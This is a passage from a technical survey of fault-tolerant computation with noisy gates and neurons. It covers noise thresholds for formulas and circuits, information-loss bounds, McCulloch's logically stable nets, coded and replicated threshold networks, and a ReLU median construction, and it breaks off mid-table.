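| 3 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 30.2% | 80% |

Tan and colleagues proved that when q is prime, three-input gates can also compute every function for ε up to the limit in the table. They conjecture the same for larger odd numbers of inputs. With enough inputs per gate, reliable computation is possible for any ε below (q − 1)/q, the value at which a gate's output is completely random.

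With three or more values, restored signals are still fairly clear at the noise limit for three inputs. With five values and 13.3% noise, for example, they are wrong only 20% of the time. Ordinary addition and multiplication modulo q can therefore do the computing without a special gate like XNAND. Strong signals can survive at slightly higher noise, up to 2/11 (18.2%) for three values and 4/21 (19.0%) for five, although weak ones fade. The formula for three inputs is therefore a proven lower bound on the threshold but may not be the threshold itself.

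### A third value as an error flag

Tan and colleagues also used three-valued signals for ordinary binary computation. The values 0 and 1 carry the data, and 2 is a flag for a suspected error. Two gates with two inputs each do the work:

| Inputs, in either order | Restoring gate | Computing gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
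| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

If two copies of a bit disagree, the restoring gate outputs a flag instead of 0 or 1. If only one copy is a flag, the gate outputs the other copy. At 10% noise, where formulas of binary two-input gates fail, a wire that should carry 0 settles at a 74% chance of carrying 0, 8% of carrying 1 and 18% of carrying a flag. This scheme works for any noise level ε below 1/6, almost twice the binary threshold of 8.856%.

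Much of this gain comes from the noise model. At ε = 1/6, a gate that should output 0 outputs 1 in 8.3% of cases and a flag in another 8.3%. It therefore flips data bits slightly less often than a binary gate at the binary threshold, and half of its errors are flags, which the next gate can detect. Tan and colleagues caution that error rates are not strictly comparable between different numbers of signal values, and suggest comparing the energy that each kind of circuit needs instead.

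### Perfect XOR gates

So far, all the gates in a formula have been noisy. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, considered formulas in which AND gates fail with probability ε but XOR gates are perfect. The threshold is again exactly 1/6. Brassard and colleagues had already shown that computation is possible below this level, using the formula

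((a XOR c) AND (a XOR b)) XOR a.

This starts with a and flips it if b and c both differ from it, which gives the majority of the three. Only the AND gate can fail, so the result has the same error probability as a single noisy majority gate.

The usual impossibility proof does not work here, because perfect XOR gates can carry a bit through any number of layers without loss, for example to compute the parity of any number of bits. Shutty and colleagues therefore first gave the XOR gates a little noise and proved that computation fails when ε is above 1/6. They then used their result that whenever reliable computation is possible, it remains possible with slightly more noise. If formulas with perfect XOR gates worked at ε = 1/6, they would also work with slightly noisier gates of both kinds, which the first step had ruled out.

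The table lists the thresholds for formulas whose gates fail independently. Except in the second row, all the noisy gates in a formula have the same failure probability.

| Component | Threshold | Exact? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input gates of any type | 8.856% | Yes | Evans and Pippenger; Unger |
| Two-input gates with unequal failure rates up to a maximum | Below 8.856% | No, value unknown | Unger |
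| Three-input gates | 1/6 (16.67%) | Yes | Hajek and Weller |
| Five-input gates | 23.33% | Yes | Evans and Schulman |
| Seven-input gates | 27.14% | Yes | Evans and Schulman |
| Three-input gates with q signal values, q prime and above 2 | At least (q − 1)/(q(q + 1)) | No, lower bound | Tan and colleagues |
| Two-input gates with a third value as an error flag | At least 1/6 | No, lower bound | Tan and colleagues |
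| Noisy AND gates with perfect XOR gates | 1/6 | Yes | Shutty and colleagues |

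## Limits from information lost at each noisy unit

The exact thresholds so far are for formulas. The best known limits for circuits come from measuring how much information about an input can reach the output. This reasoning applies to every type of gate and, with some changes, to neurons.

### What a noisy gate passes on

Let X be an input bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The mutual information between X and a wire is the number of bits by which the wire's value reduces the uncertainty about X. It is 1 if the wire always reveals X and 0 if the two are independent. If the wire differs from X with probability δ, whichever value X has, the information is 1 − h(δ), where

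h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

An error rate of 10% leaves 0.53 bits, and an error rate of 40% leaves only 0.03.

Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, found a simple way to bound the information lost at each gate. A gate that flips its result with probability ε behaves like one that, with probability 2ε, replaces its result with a fair coin toss, since the coin is wrong half the time. Even an observer who knew which outputs were coin tosses could learn about X only from the others. The gate therefore passes on at most a fraction 1 − 2ε of the information about X in its result.

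Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, lowered the bound on this fraction to (1 − 2ε)². The reason for the square is easiest to see with a weak signal. If a wire agrees with X with probability ½ + m, where m is small, the information it carries about X is approximately proportional to m². Noise multiplies m by 1 − 2ε, so it multiplies the information by about (1 − 2ε)². Evans and Schulman proved that no signal keeps a larger share. Strong signals keep a smaller one. With 10% noise, a wire that carried X perfectly drops from 1 bit to 0.53, although the bound would allow 0.64.

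Sun derives the general version, for gates that turn a 0 into a 1 with probability a and a 1 into a 0 with probability b. The largest share that such a gate can pass on is

1 − (√(b(1 − a)) + √(a(1 − b)))².

If a neuron's only errors are losing 1s, each with probability b, as in a step neuron with missing signals, it can pass on at most a fraction 1 − b of the information. A neuron that loses 20% of its 1s can pass on up to 80% of the information, while one that flips both values 20% of the time can pass on at most 36%.

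### Counting the routes to the output

Some gain must offset the information lost at each noisy gate, and only gates that combine several inputs can provide it. If a function depends on n variables, we can fix all of them except one, X, so that the answer still depends on X. In a formula, a gate's inputs receive their information about X through separate sets of faulty gates, so together they hold at most the sum of what each holds alone. If a gate can pass on at most a fraction c of the information it receives, its output holds at most c times this sum.

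Repeating this at every gate gives a bound for the whole formula. Each route from X to the output contributes at most c^ℓ bits, where ℓ is the number of gates on the route. To be wrong with probability at most δ, the output must hold at least Δ = 1 − h(δ) bits about each variable in turn. Adding up the n variables gives

nΔ ≤ the sum of c^ℓ over all routes from any variable to the output.

With k inputs per gate, each extra level multiplies the number of routes by at most k and the contribution of each route by c. The bound on their total contribution therefore shrinks with depth only if kc is less than 1.

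If kc is at most 1, the sum is at most 1 however deep the network is, so Δ is at most 1/n. A network computing a function of 1,000 variables then has an error of at least 48% on some input. Limiting the error to 10% requires a Δ of at least 0.53, which is more than 1/2, so the network cannot meet that limit even for a function of two variables.

If kc is greater than 1, the sum can grow as fast as (kc)^d, where d is the depth, and the argument no longer rules out reliable computation. With c = (1 − 2ε)², reliable computation therefore requires

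ε < ½ − 1/(2√k).

This is 14.64% for two inputs and 21.13% for three. Pippenger's larger value of c gives the weaker limits of 25% and 33.3%.

Pippenger noted that a limit below one half may seem surprising, because a communication channel can carry some information at any error rate below one half. At 20% noise, for example, suitable codes with a perfect encoder and decoder can send a message reliably with about 3.6 uses of the channel per bit. In a noisy network, however, the gates that encode and decode also lose information, and two-input gates with 20% noise cannot compensate for that loss.

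### Extending the argument to circuits

Pippenger's proof fails for circuits because two wires together can carry more information about X than the sum of what each carries alone. Suppose an earlier gate produces a random bit Z, one wire carries Z, and another carries X XOR Z. Neither wire alone gives any information about X, but the two together determine it. Tomás Feder soon extended Pippenger's limit to circuits, and Evans and Schulman's sharper limit also holds for them.

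Sun's version of the proof takes the gates in order, each after the gates it reads, and adds their output wires to a collection one at a time. Each new wire adds at most c times the information that the gate's inputs would have added. This bound accounts for the information already in the collection, so the inputs need not be independent, but the gate's own noise must be independent of what came before. The sum over routes is the same as for a formula.

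### How much deeper a noisy network has to be

Even without noise, a network of k-input gates needs a depth of at least log n / log k for a function of n variables, because a shallower one cannot reach all of them. The inequality nΔ ≤ (kc)^d raises this minimum to

d ≥ log(nΔ) / log(kc).

For a million variables, 5% noise and an output error of at most 10%, the minimum rises from 20 levels to 28 with two-input gates, and from 13 to 15 with three-input gates. As n grows, the ratio of the two minimum depths approaches log k / log(kc):

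| Gate noise | Two inputs | Three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 8% | 2.01 | 1.47 |
| 14% | 19.2 | 2.49 |
| 20% | impossible | 14.3 |

Known constructions need much more depth than this, especially when the noise is low. Pippenger compared his bound with a network that computes with three-input parity gates and restores its signals with von Neumann's majority votes. If the gates fail once in a million uses, a vote reduces the error rate to about one in a million, and each layer of parity gates roughly triples it. Because a vote roughly squares the error rate, the network doesn't need another until the rate reaches about one in a thousand. That takes six layers, so about one layer in seven must restore the signals. Evans and Schulman's factor requires only about four extra layers per million. Pippenger left open whether a better construction or a better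 proof would close the gap.

### The gap for circuits

Circuits can tolerate at least as much noise as formulas, and the information argument sets an upper limit.

| Inputs per gate | Formulas work below | Circuits fail at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.856% | 14.64% |
| 3 | 16.67% | 21.13% |
| 5 | 23.33% | 27.64% |
| 101 | 43.78% | 45.02% |

It is unknown whether circuits can compute reliably at error rates between the two figures. For two-input gates, both figures date from the 1990s, and neither appears to have been improved since. In *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*, Yang (2024) describes the circuit threshold as open for every fan-in and Evans and Schulman's limit as the best known. Sun's essay of September 2025 still lists whether that limit can be reached as an open question. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026) use the same factor k(1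 − 2ε)² for noisy logic in *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components*.

The bound from this argument is probably too loose because it accounts only for information lost to noise. A gate also loses information by turning several inputs into one bit. Three weak, independent copies of X hold three times the information of one copy, but a noiseless majority vote multiplies the margin by only 1.5 and therefore the information by only 2.25. Replacing 3 with 2.25 in the condition kc > 1 gives ε < 1/6, the exact threshold for three-input formulas. The same correction explains the thresholds for larger odd fan-ins. As the number of weak copies grows, the share of their information that a majority vote keeps approaches 2/π, or about 64%.

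In a circuit, the signals entering a gate may depend on one another, and nobody has proved that the gate must then lose as much information as it does when they are independent. If Unger's conjecture is true, the threshold for two-input circuits is at the lower end of the range.

Yang calls the upper limit asymptotically tight because both columns approach 50% as the fan-in k grows. Their distances from 50% still differ by a factor of about 1.25 for large k.

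### Neurons with thousands of inputs

A step neuron that sometimes flips its output is a gate with a large fan-in, so the limit applies to it directly. However, the limit is very weak for such neurons. With 10,000 inputs per neuron, it rules out reliable computation only at 49.5% noise or more, and 10% noise raises the minimum depth by about 5%. These figures assume that a neuron with 10,000 inputs fails no more often than one with two. If each additional input makes the neuron less reliable, a large fan-in helps less.

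The argument also assumes that the network must give the right answer with bounded error on every input. Neural networks often have an easier task, such as estimating a quantity with a small average error. Liu and colleagues studied this case for a receiver that estimates a quantity from a noisy transmission. They compared how many bits of information the task requires with how many the receiver's unreliable parts can carry. A part that flips its bit 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits per use. If an estimate requires 100 bits, and all of them must pass through such parts, the receiver must use the parts at least 189 times in total.

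Suppose the receiver decodes the transmission and stores the result in unreliable parts, and a second stage works only from this stored result. The information must then cross noisy parts twice, and the minimum doubles to 378 uses. If the second stage can also read the original signal, the bound no longer includes this increase. For receivers whose control logic is also noisy, Liu and colleagues have only a conservative limit, and they leave open whether any design can reach it.

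### Energy

In many devices, the designer can make failures rarer by using more energy. Chatterjee and Varshney (2016), in *Energy-Reliability Limits in Nanoscale Feedforward Neural Networks and Formulas*, ask how much energy a reliable network needs in total. Counting gates is not enough to answer this, because a small network may need very reliable gates, which use more energy. The latest version, from March 2020, covers both feedforward neural networks and formulas. In it, they prove that if all gates run at the same electrical operating point, the minimum energy grows faster than linearly with the number of inputs, for any useful level of reliability.

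Pippenger's route counting shows why this is so for formulas. At a fixed noise level, a formula needs at least (nΔ)^R leaves, where R is the depth ratio in the table above. With two-input gates and a permitted output error of 10%, a formula for a function of a million variables needs at least 170 million leaves at 5% noise and 1.2 million at 1% noise. The designer can keep the number of gates closer to n by making each gate more reliable as n grows, but each gate then uses more energy, so the energy per input rises either way.

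Some newer technologies, such as spin electronics, allow different gates to run at different operating points. Chatterjee and Varshney show that the energy can then grow in proportion to the number of inputs. In a tree, information from every input has to pass through the few gates near the output, and making so few gates reliable takes little energy. A balanced tree with 1,024 inputs has 512 gates in the first level and one in the tenth. If first-level gates get one unit of energy each, second-level gates two, and so on, the total is 2,036 units, or about two per input. Giving every gate ten units, as the last one gets, would take 10,230.

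Chatterjee and Varshney (2017), in *Energy-reliability limits in nanoscale neural networks*, had earlier derived an energy minimum for multilayer networks of binary neurons and a simple rule for dividing energy among the layers. They suggested that the mathematics also helps explain how mammalian brains use energy for sensory processing. In a University of Illinois news article, *CSL professor explores the limits of AI*, Arp (2020) reports that several measurable properties of the mammalian sensory cortex agree with the theory. This agreement is weak evidence that noise explains those properties, because a brain has other reasons to economize on energy.

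### Gaussian noise and bounded signals

For neurons with continuous outputs, the loss depends on the range of the signal as well as on the noise. Suppose that a neuron's output lies between 0 and w before Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added. The noisy outputs for 0 and w follow two bell curves, which overlap. The area that they share is

q = 2Φ(−w/(2σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Every output between 0 and w gives a bell curve that also covers this shared area. Pippenger's coin toss therefore has an equivalent here: with probability q, the neuron behaves as if it had discarded its signal and drawn a random number from a fixed distribution. It passes on at most a fraction 1 − q of the information.

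With a signal range of w = 1 and noise of σ = 0.25, q is 4.6%, so each use of a noisy unit destroys at least 4.6% of the information. If the range is ten times as wide, q is less than 10⁻⁸⁸. A sigmoid neuron has a bounded output, so it always loses at least some fixed share. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, and multiplying all its signals by ten has the same effect as dividing the noise by ten. Unbounded signals therefore have no minimum loss above zero that applies in every case.

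Limiting the average power of the signal does not guarantee that each unit loses a fixed fraction of the information. A neuron could stay silent 99% of the time and send a pulse of height 10σ in the remaining 1%. The average squared signal is only σ², but a receiver with a threshold of 5σ misreads a given signal less than once in three million uses. Polyanskiy and Wu (2016) proved in *Dissipation of Information in Channels With Input Constraints* that information still fades in long chains of such units, but far more slowly than in chains of noisy gates.

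### Recurrent networks of fixed size

A recurrent network feeds its outputs back to its inputs, so a fixed number of neurons can process an input of any length, one symbol at a time. Without noise, such a network can be very powerful, because a single continuous value can store an unlimited number of digits. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that even a tiny amount of analog noise removes this advantage. The network can then recognize only regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can recognize.

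Gaussian noise is more restrictive still. Maass and Sontag (1999) proved in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distributions Cannot Recognize Arbitrary Regular Languages* that networks with such noise can recognize only languages in which the last few symbols of a long string decide whether it belongs. For example, no such network can reliably tell whether a string of any length begins with 0, although a finite automaton can do so by remembering one bit.

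The overlap q explains the result. If the network has N neurons with independent noise, then at each step all of them discard their signals at once with probability at least qᴺ, leaving the network with no memory of anything it has read. The probability that this has not happened after t steps is at most (1 − qᴺ)ᵗ, which falls towards zero as t grows. The network can recognize the first symbol with 90% reliability, whichever symbol it is, only if this probability is at least 80%. The table shows the longest strings for which that is possible with w = 1 and σ = 0.25.

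| Neurons | Longest string the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 107 |
| 3 | 2,368 |
| 10 | about 6 trillion |

These are upper limits, and real networks may forget much sooner. The theorem assumes that the noise can occasionally be large enough to erase any state. If the noise never exceeds a small fixed size, step neurons with a sufficient margin can remove it at every time step, and a fixed network can recognize any regular language.

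The theorem does not conflict with fault-tolerant computation, because it applies to a fixed network whose input can grow without limit. In fault-tolerant computation, the network can be larger for a longer computation, as in the theorem that Zlokapa and colleagues proved for noisy neurons. In the bound above, the possible memory time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the number needed to remember a bit for T steps grows only in proportion to log T. Von Neumann's bundles grow at the same rate. Maass and Sontag also constructed feedforward networks that tolerate Gaussian noise, which is possible because these networks have to preserve their signals only through a fixed number of layers.

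## Threshold neurons

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced the step neuron, or McCulloch–Pitts neuron, in 1943. It is the neuron model closest to a logic gate, and it either fires, outputting 1, or stays silent. Because it can take hundreds of inputs, the correct ones can outweigh the wrong ones as it computes, but each extra input can also bring in a stray signal.

Von Neumann asked the neurophysiologist McCulloch how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. McCulloch recalled in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann also asked how he could still think, speak and walk after drinking three glasses of whiskey or three cups of coffee, enough to change the firing thresholds of his neurons.

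### McCulloch's reply to von Neumann

McCulloch thought von Neumann's bundles needed far too many neurons, and better ones than real brains have. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he blamed this on three "unfortunate" assumptions.

The first was that all the neurons compute the same function. This does not use the redundancy in logic, since a neuron that computes the wrong function still gives the right output for most inputs. For example, if an AND neuron's firing threshold drops a little, it may fire when only input B is on, but still respond correctly to the other three input combinations.

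The second was that each neuron has only two inputs. At 0.5% noise, von Neumann needed 15,000 neurons per operation to keep errors to roughly one in a million. McCulloch's colleague Leo Verbeek calculated that ten neurons achieve the same reliability if each receives every wire in the input bundles. Such a neuron can compute correctly even when a few wires are wrong, so the network needs no separate restoring layers. If ten neurons flip their outputs independently 0.5% of the time, four or more are wrong only about once in 8 million uses. Jack Cowan, another member of the group, later cautioned in *Neuronal Nets* that this saving depends crucially on neurons with many inputs being as reliable as neurons with few.

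The third assumption was that errors appear on a neuron's output whatever its inputs are. McCulloch accepted this for dying neurons, which can fire long bursts unrelated to their input. But a small fluctuation in the firing threshold changes the output only if the weighted sum of the inputs is close to the threshold, so a designer can arrange for the resulting errors to occur where they do no harm. Manuel Blum, a student in the group, worked out how many such errors a network can tolerate. McCulloch, Arbib and Cowan report his result in *Neurological Models and Integrated Processes* for 100 neurons that each read 100 inputs and feed one output neuron. The output is always right even if the first-layer neurons respond correctly to only 8% of their input patterns and the output neuron to only 2%, provided that the neurons never fail on those patterns. Blum's neurons also need inputs that can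 block one another, which lets them compute functions such as exclusive-or that no single McCulloch–Pitts neuron can compute.

### When all firing thresholds shift together

Alcohol, anesthetics and changes in blood chemistry affect many neurons in the same way. According to McCulloch, Arbib and Cowan, firing thresholds double when the brain's pH falls from 7.2 to 7.0 and drop by about half when it rises to 7.4. People can safely cause changes nearly this large by holding their breath or breathing too fast. McCulloch's *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* gives the example of ether, which raises firing thresholds in the cortex and spinal cord by about 200%, though the patient continues to breathe.

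McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues, in *Neurophysiology*, describe "logically stable" nets, whose output stays the same although every neuron in them computes a new function. Here is a small net of this kind, which computes A AND B with three neurons:

- f fires if A + 2B ≥ 3.
- g fires if −A − 2B ≥ −1.
- The output neuron fires if f − 2g ≥ 1.

Now lower all three firing thresholds by 1, to 2, −2 and 0:

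| A | B | f, g before | Output before | f, g after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

When only B is on, the shift makes f fire by mistake. The shift also makes g fire, and g inhibits the output neuron twice as strongly as f excites it, so the net still computes AND.

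This protection holds only over a narrow range of thresholds. If the firing thresholds drop by another step, the net computes OR instead. If they rise by one step from their original values, the output neuron never fires. McCulloch and colleagues call it convulsion when the output neuron always fires and coma when it never fires. They counted 64 logically stable nets for each function that, like AND, is 1 for only one of the four input combinations.

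Independent shifts require a different design. Suppose that each firing threshold in the net above has a 10% chance of dropping by one step. When only B is on, the output is then wrong 17% of the time, whereas a single AND neuron that fires when A + 2B ≥ 3 would be wrong only 10% of the time. Two AND neurons that fail on different inputs do better. If f fires when A + 2B ≥ 3 and g fires when 2A + B ≥ 3, a one-step drop makes f wrong only when B alone is on, and g wrong only when A alone is on. An output neuron that fires when 2f + g ≥ 3 is then wrong only if the thresholds of both f and the output neuron have dropped, which happens 1% of the time. If all the thresholds drop together, however, this net fails every time B alone is on.

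Neither design solves von Neumann's original problem. McCulloch and colleagues concede that adding layers to such nets does not improve reliability if neurons fire or fail at random regardless of their input.

### Winograd and Cowan's coded nets

Ten neurons that all compute the same function carry only one bit. Communication codes need less redundancy. For example, a standard code carries four bits on seven wires and can correct an error on any one wire, while three copies of each bit would take twelve.

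In a 1963 monograph, Shmuel Winograd and Cowan applied such codes to computation. A group of n neurons jointly computes m functions, so each function takes n/m neurons instead of n. Each layer receives a coded message with some errors, decodes it, computes the next step and encodes the result. Each neuron does all of this for its own part of the code by computing one complicated function of its inputs. No neuron then has a task of its own. McCulloch compared asking what one neuron does to asking what the third letter of English words does.

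The result is a counterpart of Claude Shannon's theorem on noisy communication channels. Repetition requires ever more neurons per function as the error is reduced, but suitable codes can keep this ratio, n/m, fixed while the error falls towards zero. The exception is errors in the last layer, which cannot be corrected. The nets also tolerate a limited share of wrong connections.

But greater reliability requires longer codes, which require neurons with more connections that compute more complicated functions. Winograd and Cowan assumed that this added complexity does not make a neuron fail more often. If each connection instead added a 0.01% chance of error, a neuron with 1,000 connections would err about 10% of the time, and one with 5,000 about 39% of the time. McCulloch, Arbib and Cowan acknowledge that the redundancy has to be higher if errors increase with complexity.

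They defend the assumption by arguing that the neurons with the most connections are also the largest and therefore the steadiest. Their evidence is weak. Verveen measured firing threshold fluctuations of about 1% in frog nerve fibers 4 micrometers thick and 0.5% in cuttlefish fibers 250 micrometers thick, so the fluctuation only halved in fibers about 60 times as thick. A steady firing threshold also does not show that a neuron can decode messages without error.

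The assumption also leaves out noise in the decoder. In Shannon's theorem the decoder is perfect, and in Winograd and Cowan's nets it is inside a neuron that can fail only at its output. Cowan later concluded that each of their complex neurons is best interpreted as a set of simpler cells. If those cells are noisy and each has a fixed number of inputs, errors can also occur during decoding. The lower bound for parity then applies again, and the redundancy has to grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs to the parity function.

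In both codes and majority votes, permanently faulty inputs can also outvote reliable ones. Cowan describes a remedy by W. H. Pierce, who gave each input a weight of ln((1 − p)/p), where p is its probability of error. An input wrong 1% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and one wrong 30% of the time gets 0.85, so the better input outvotes five of the worse ones. An input that is right only half the time gets a weight of zero. The neuron can estimate these weights by counting how often each input agrees with its output.

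### Replicating every neuron

Pierce also developed interwoven redundancy, in which a network contains several copies of each component and every copy reads all the copies of its inputs. In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, Charles Norton applies this scheme to threshold neurons and proves how much noise it can tolerate. Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified the theorems.

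The neurons in these networks have weights of −1, 0 or 1, and their pre-activation z is always an integer. They fire when z is 0 or more, so setting the threshold at −½ gives them a margin of ½.

Now make r copies of every neuron, where r is odd, and let each copy read all r copies of every input. With suitably adjusted constants, the new pre-activation is

rz + (r − 1)/2,

whose distance from −½ is r times the original distance. The margin is therefore at least r/2. For example, an OR neuron with three copies of each input fires when it receives at least two signals. If one of its inputs is on, it should receive three signals, and if none is on, it should receive none. In both cases one wrong copy does no harm. The network has r times as many neurons as before and r² times as many connections.

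### Why Gaussian noise has no limit here

Suppose each neuron adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its pre-activation. The noise enters once per neuron, however many inputs it has, so extra copies increase the margin without increasing the noise. The table shows how often a neuron with the smallest possible margin gives the wrong output.

| Copies | Margin | Errors at σ = 1 | Errors at σ = 3 |
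|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 31% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 3 in a million | 6.7% |
| 27 | 13.5 | about 10⁻⁴¹ | 3 in a million |

Three times as much noise takes three times as many copies. For a network of M neurons to run for T steps with a total error probability of at most δ, it is enough that

r ≥ 2√2 · σ · √(ln(TrM/δ)).

The method works at any noise level σ, because the left side grows much faster with r than the right side, so a large enough r always satisfies the inequality. This does not contradict the limits for noisy gates, because those limits assume a fixed failure probability, while here the designer can make each neuron's failure probability as small as necessary. The method overcomes the noise by strengthening the signal. The copies are not essential, since weights of size r would give a single neuron the same margin.

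If the noise is on the connections instead, each additional copy adds its own noise. With r copies, the total noise grows as √r and the margin as r, so the method still works but needs more copies. For a computation of 1.7 million steps, Norton's bound on the probability of any error falls below 0.1% with 5 copies if each connection's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and with 21 copies if it is 0.10.

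### Why flipped outputs have one

In von Neumann's noise model, any flip in a neuron's output happens after the neuron has compared the sum of its inputs with its firing threshold, so a larger margin cannot prevent it. The margin can only help keep the wrong signal from changing the outputs of neurons in the next layer.

Let k be the largest fan-in in the original network, so that after replication a neuron reads up to kr wires. Each wrong wire changes the pre-activation by 1. The neuron can therefore compute the wrong value only if at least (r + 1)/2 of its wires are wrong. Counting the possible sets of wrong wires gives a probability of at most

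(2ekε)^((r+1)/2),

where e is about 2.718. If ε is below 1/(2ek), this falls exponentially as r grows, and enough copies make any computation reliable. For neurons with two inputs and ε = 0.5%, seven copies are enough to keep the risk below one in a million, since at least four of 14 wires would have to be wrong. This is in line with Verbeek's ten neurons.

At higher noise, an OR neuron can fail however many copies are used. When all k of its inputs are off, it should receive no signals, and its margin is r/2. But each of its kr wires is on by mistake with probability ε, so it receives krε stray signals on average. If ε is above 1/(2k), this average exceeds the margin, and the neuron usually fires. Extra copies then make failure more likely, because the average and the margin both grow in proportion to r, while the number of stray signals stays relatively closer to its average.

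The last column of the table gives the average number of stray signals with 101 copies and ε = 0.1%. The margin is 50.5 in each row.

| Fan-in k | Works below 1/(2ek) | OR fails above 1/(2k) | Stray signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2% | 25% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.18% | 0.5% | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.018% | 0.05% | 101 |

The factor of e between the two limits comes from counting sets of wrong wires loosely. For any ε below 1/(2k), the average number of wrong wires is less than r/2, and with enough copies the actual number almost never reaches r/2.

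### OR neurons and majority neurons

The limit of 1/(2k) falls as neurons get more inputs, while the thresholds for formulas of majority gates rise towards 50%. The difference comes from how far a neuron's sum is from its firing threshold, compared with how far input errors move the sum on average.

When an OR neuron should be silent, an error on any of its k inputs raises the sum, and without copies the firing threshold is only ½ away. If all k inputs of a majority neuron agree, errors also shift the sum in one direction, but the threshold is k/2 away, so the average shift of kε reaches it only at ε = ½. If the inputs are almost evenly split, the threshold is again ½ away, but the errors nearly cancel because 0s flipped to 1 raise the sum and 1s flipped to 0 lower it. The average shift is then only ε, so the limit is still ½. This limit applies to replicated neurons whose inputs are correct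 apart from the latest flips, and is different from the thresholds for formulas.

The weakness of OR depends on its firing threshold. In the table's example with 1,000 inputs, an OR neuron receives about 101 signals when all its inputs are off and about 202 when one is on, each with a standard deviation of about 10. The standard construction's threshold of 50.5 lies below both counts, whereas a threshold of 151 separates them well. But the designer must know the failure rate to choose that threshold. If the neurons became perfect, one active input would give only 101 signals, and the OR neuron would not fire. More reliable neurons can therefore make the computation worse, as more reliable gates can in formulas of NAND gates.

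A safer remedy is to split a large OR into a tree of smaller ones. Norton studied a small computer built from threshold neurons, in which 48 OR neurons have 128 or 256 inputs and no other neuron has more than eight. The 256-input neurons limit the guaranteed tolerance to 0.072%. Replacing all 48 with trees of eight-input ORs would raise the tolerance to 2.3%, but each step of the computer would take 17 layers instead of 13.

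### A self-copying computer under noise

This computer has a single instruction and 17,598 neurons. Arranging the neurons in layers requires additional relay neurons to pass signals on, which brings the total to 41,967. The test program outputs a complete description of the computer and the program itself, producing 305,508 bytes in 1,664,939 steps. Norton added Gaussian noise to every pre-activation and ended each run at the first wrong byte or when the computer halted.

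| Noise σ | One copy of each neuron | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Complete output | — |
| 0.10 | Halted after 10,517 steps and 143 bytes | Complete output |
| 0.15 | Halted after 135 steps | Complete output |
| 0.20 | Halted after 2 steps | Complete output |
| 0.25 | — | Complete output |

With three copies, the probability of failure is provably less than one in a million at σ = 0.20 and at most 27% at σ = 0.25. The completed run at σ = 0.25 is therefore expected, but it does not show that such runs almost always succeed.

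Shorter tests measured how often the computer's state first went wrong. At σ = 0.10 with one copy, this happened in 0.87% of steps. With three copies and σ = 0.30, each neuron's margin and noise both triple, so it misfires as often as before, and there are three times as many neurons. But the state, read by majority, went wrong in only 0.021% of steps, about 41 times less often, because a single wrong copy rarely changes the result.

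Inaccurate weights are a separate problem. A neuron with k active inputs still gives the right output if the error in each weight is below 1/(2k), which is 0.2% for 256 inputs. In the first 10,000 steps of a related program, no neuron had more than eight active inputs, and the computer still worked with random weight errors of up to 6.25%. Replication does not raise this tolerance if the copies all have the same error, because the total error then grows as fast as the margin.

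Norton also calculated the noise limits for a much larger network, which stores a copy of this computer as data and lets it rebuild itself. One cycle takes 96 billion steps, with 471 million neurons in each. A cycle has at least a 99.9% chance of running without error for σ up to 0.050 with one copy, 0.148 with three and 0.247 with five. These figures assume that the noise in each neuron is independent. If the noise drifts or affects many neurons together, the margin guarantees only that disturbances smaller than r/2 do no harm.

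## Rectified linear neurons that fail or carry analog noise

Unlike step neurons, ReLU neurons have continuous outputs. Repetition still protects them when signals go missing, but is much less effective against analog noise.

### A median instead of a vote

Suppose three neurons should all output 0.7, but one loses its signal and outputs 0. The average of the three outputs is 0.47, while the median, or middle value, is still 0.7. The median is correct whenever at most one of the three outputs is wrong, however large the error.

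Zlokapa and colleagues therefore replace von Neumann's majority vote with a median. Four ReLU neurons compute it from the copies a, b and c:

x = ReLU(a − b)

y = ReLU(c − a + x)

z = ReLU(b − c + x)

m = ReLU(a + b − c + y − z)

For the values 3, 1 and 2, x = 2, y = 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, z = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and m = 3 + 1 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which is the median.

The method works because a − x is the smaller of a and b, and b + x is the larger. So y is the amount by which c exceeds the smaller, and z is the amount by which c falls short of the larger. If c lies between a and b, the last line equals c. If c is the largest, z is 0 and the result is the larger of a and b. If c is the smallest, y is 0 and the result is the smaller of a and b.

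Zlokapa and colleagues include the last ReLU to stop errors from spreading, although the arithmetic does not require it. It limits the median to values of 0 or more, which is no restriction here because ReLU neurons never output negative values. The network also needs connections that skip layers, since later neurons use a, b and c as inputs again.

The four neurons can lose their own signals too. The table shows which of them have to work when the correct value is 3.

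| Copies a, b, c | x | y | z | m | Neurons that must work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | m |
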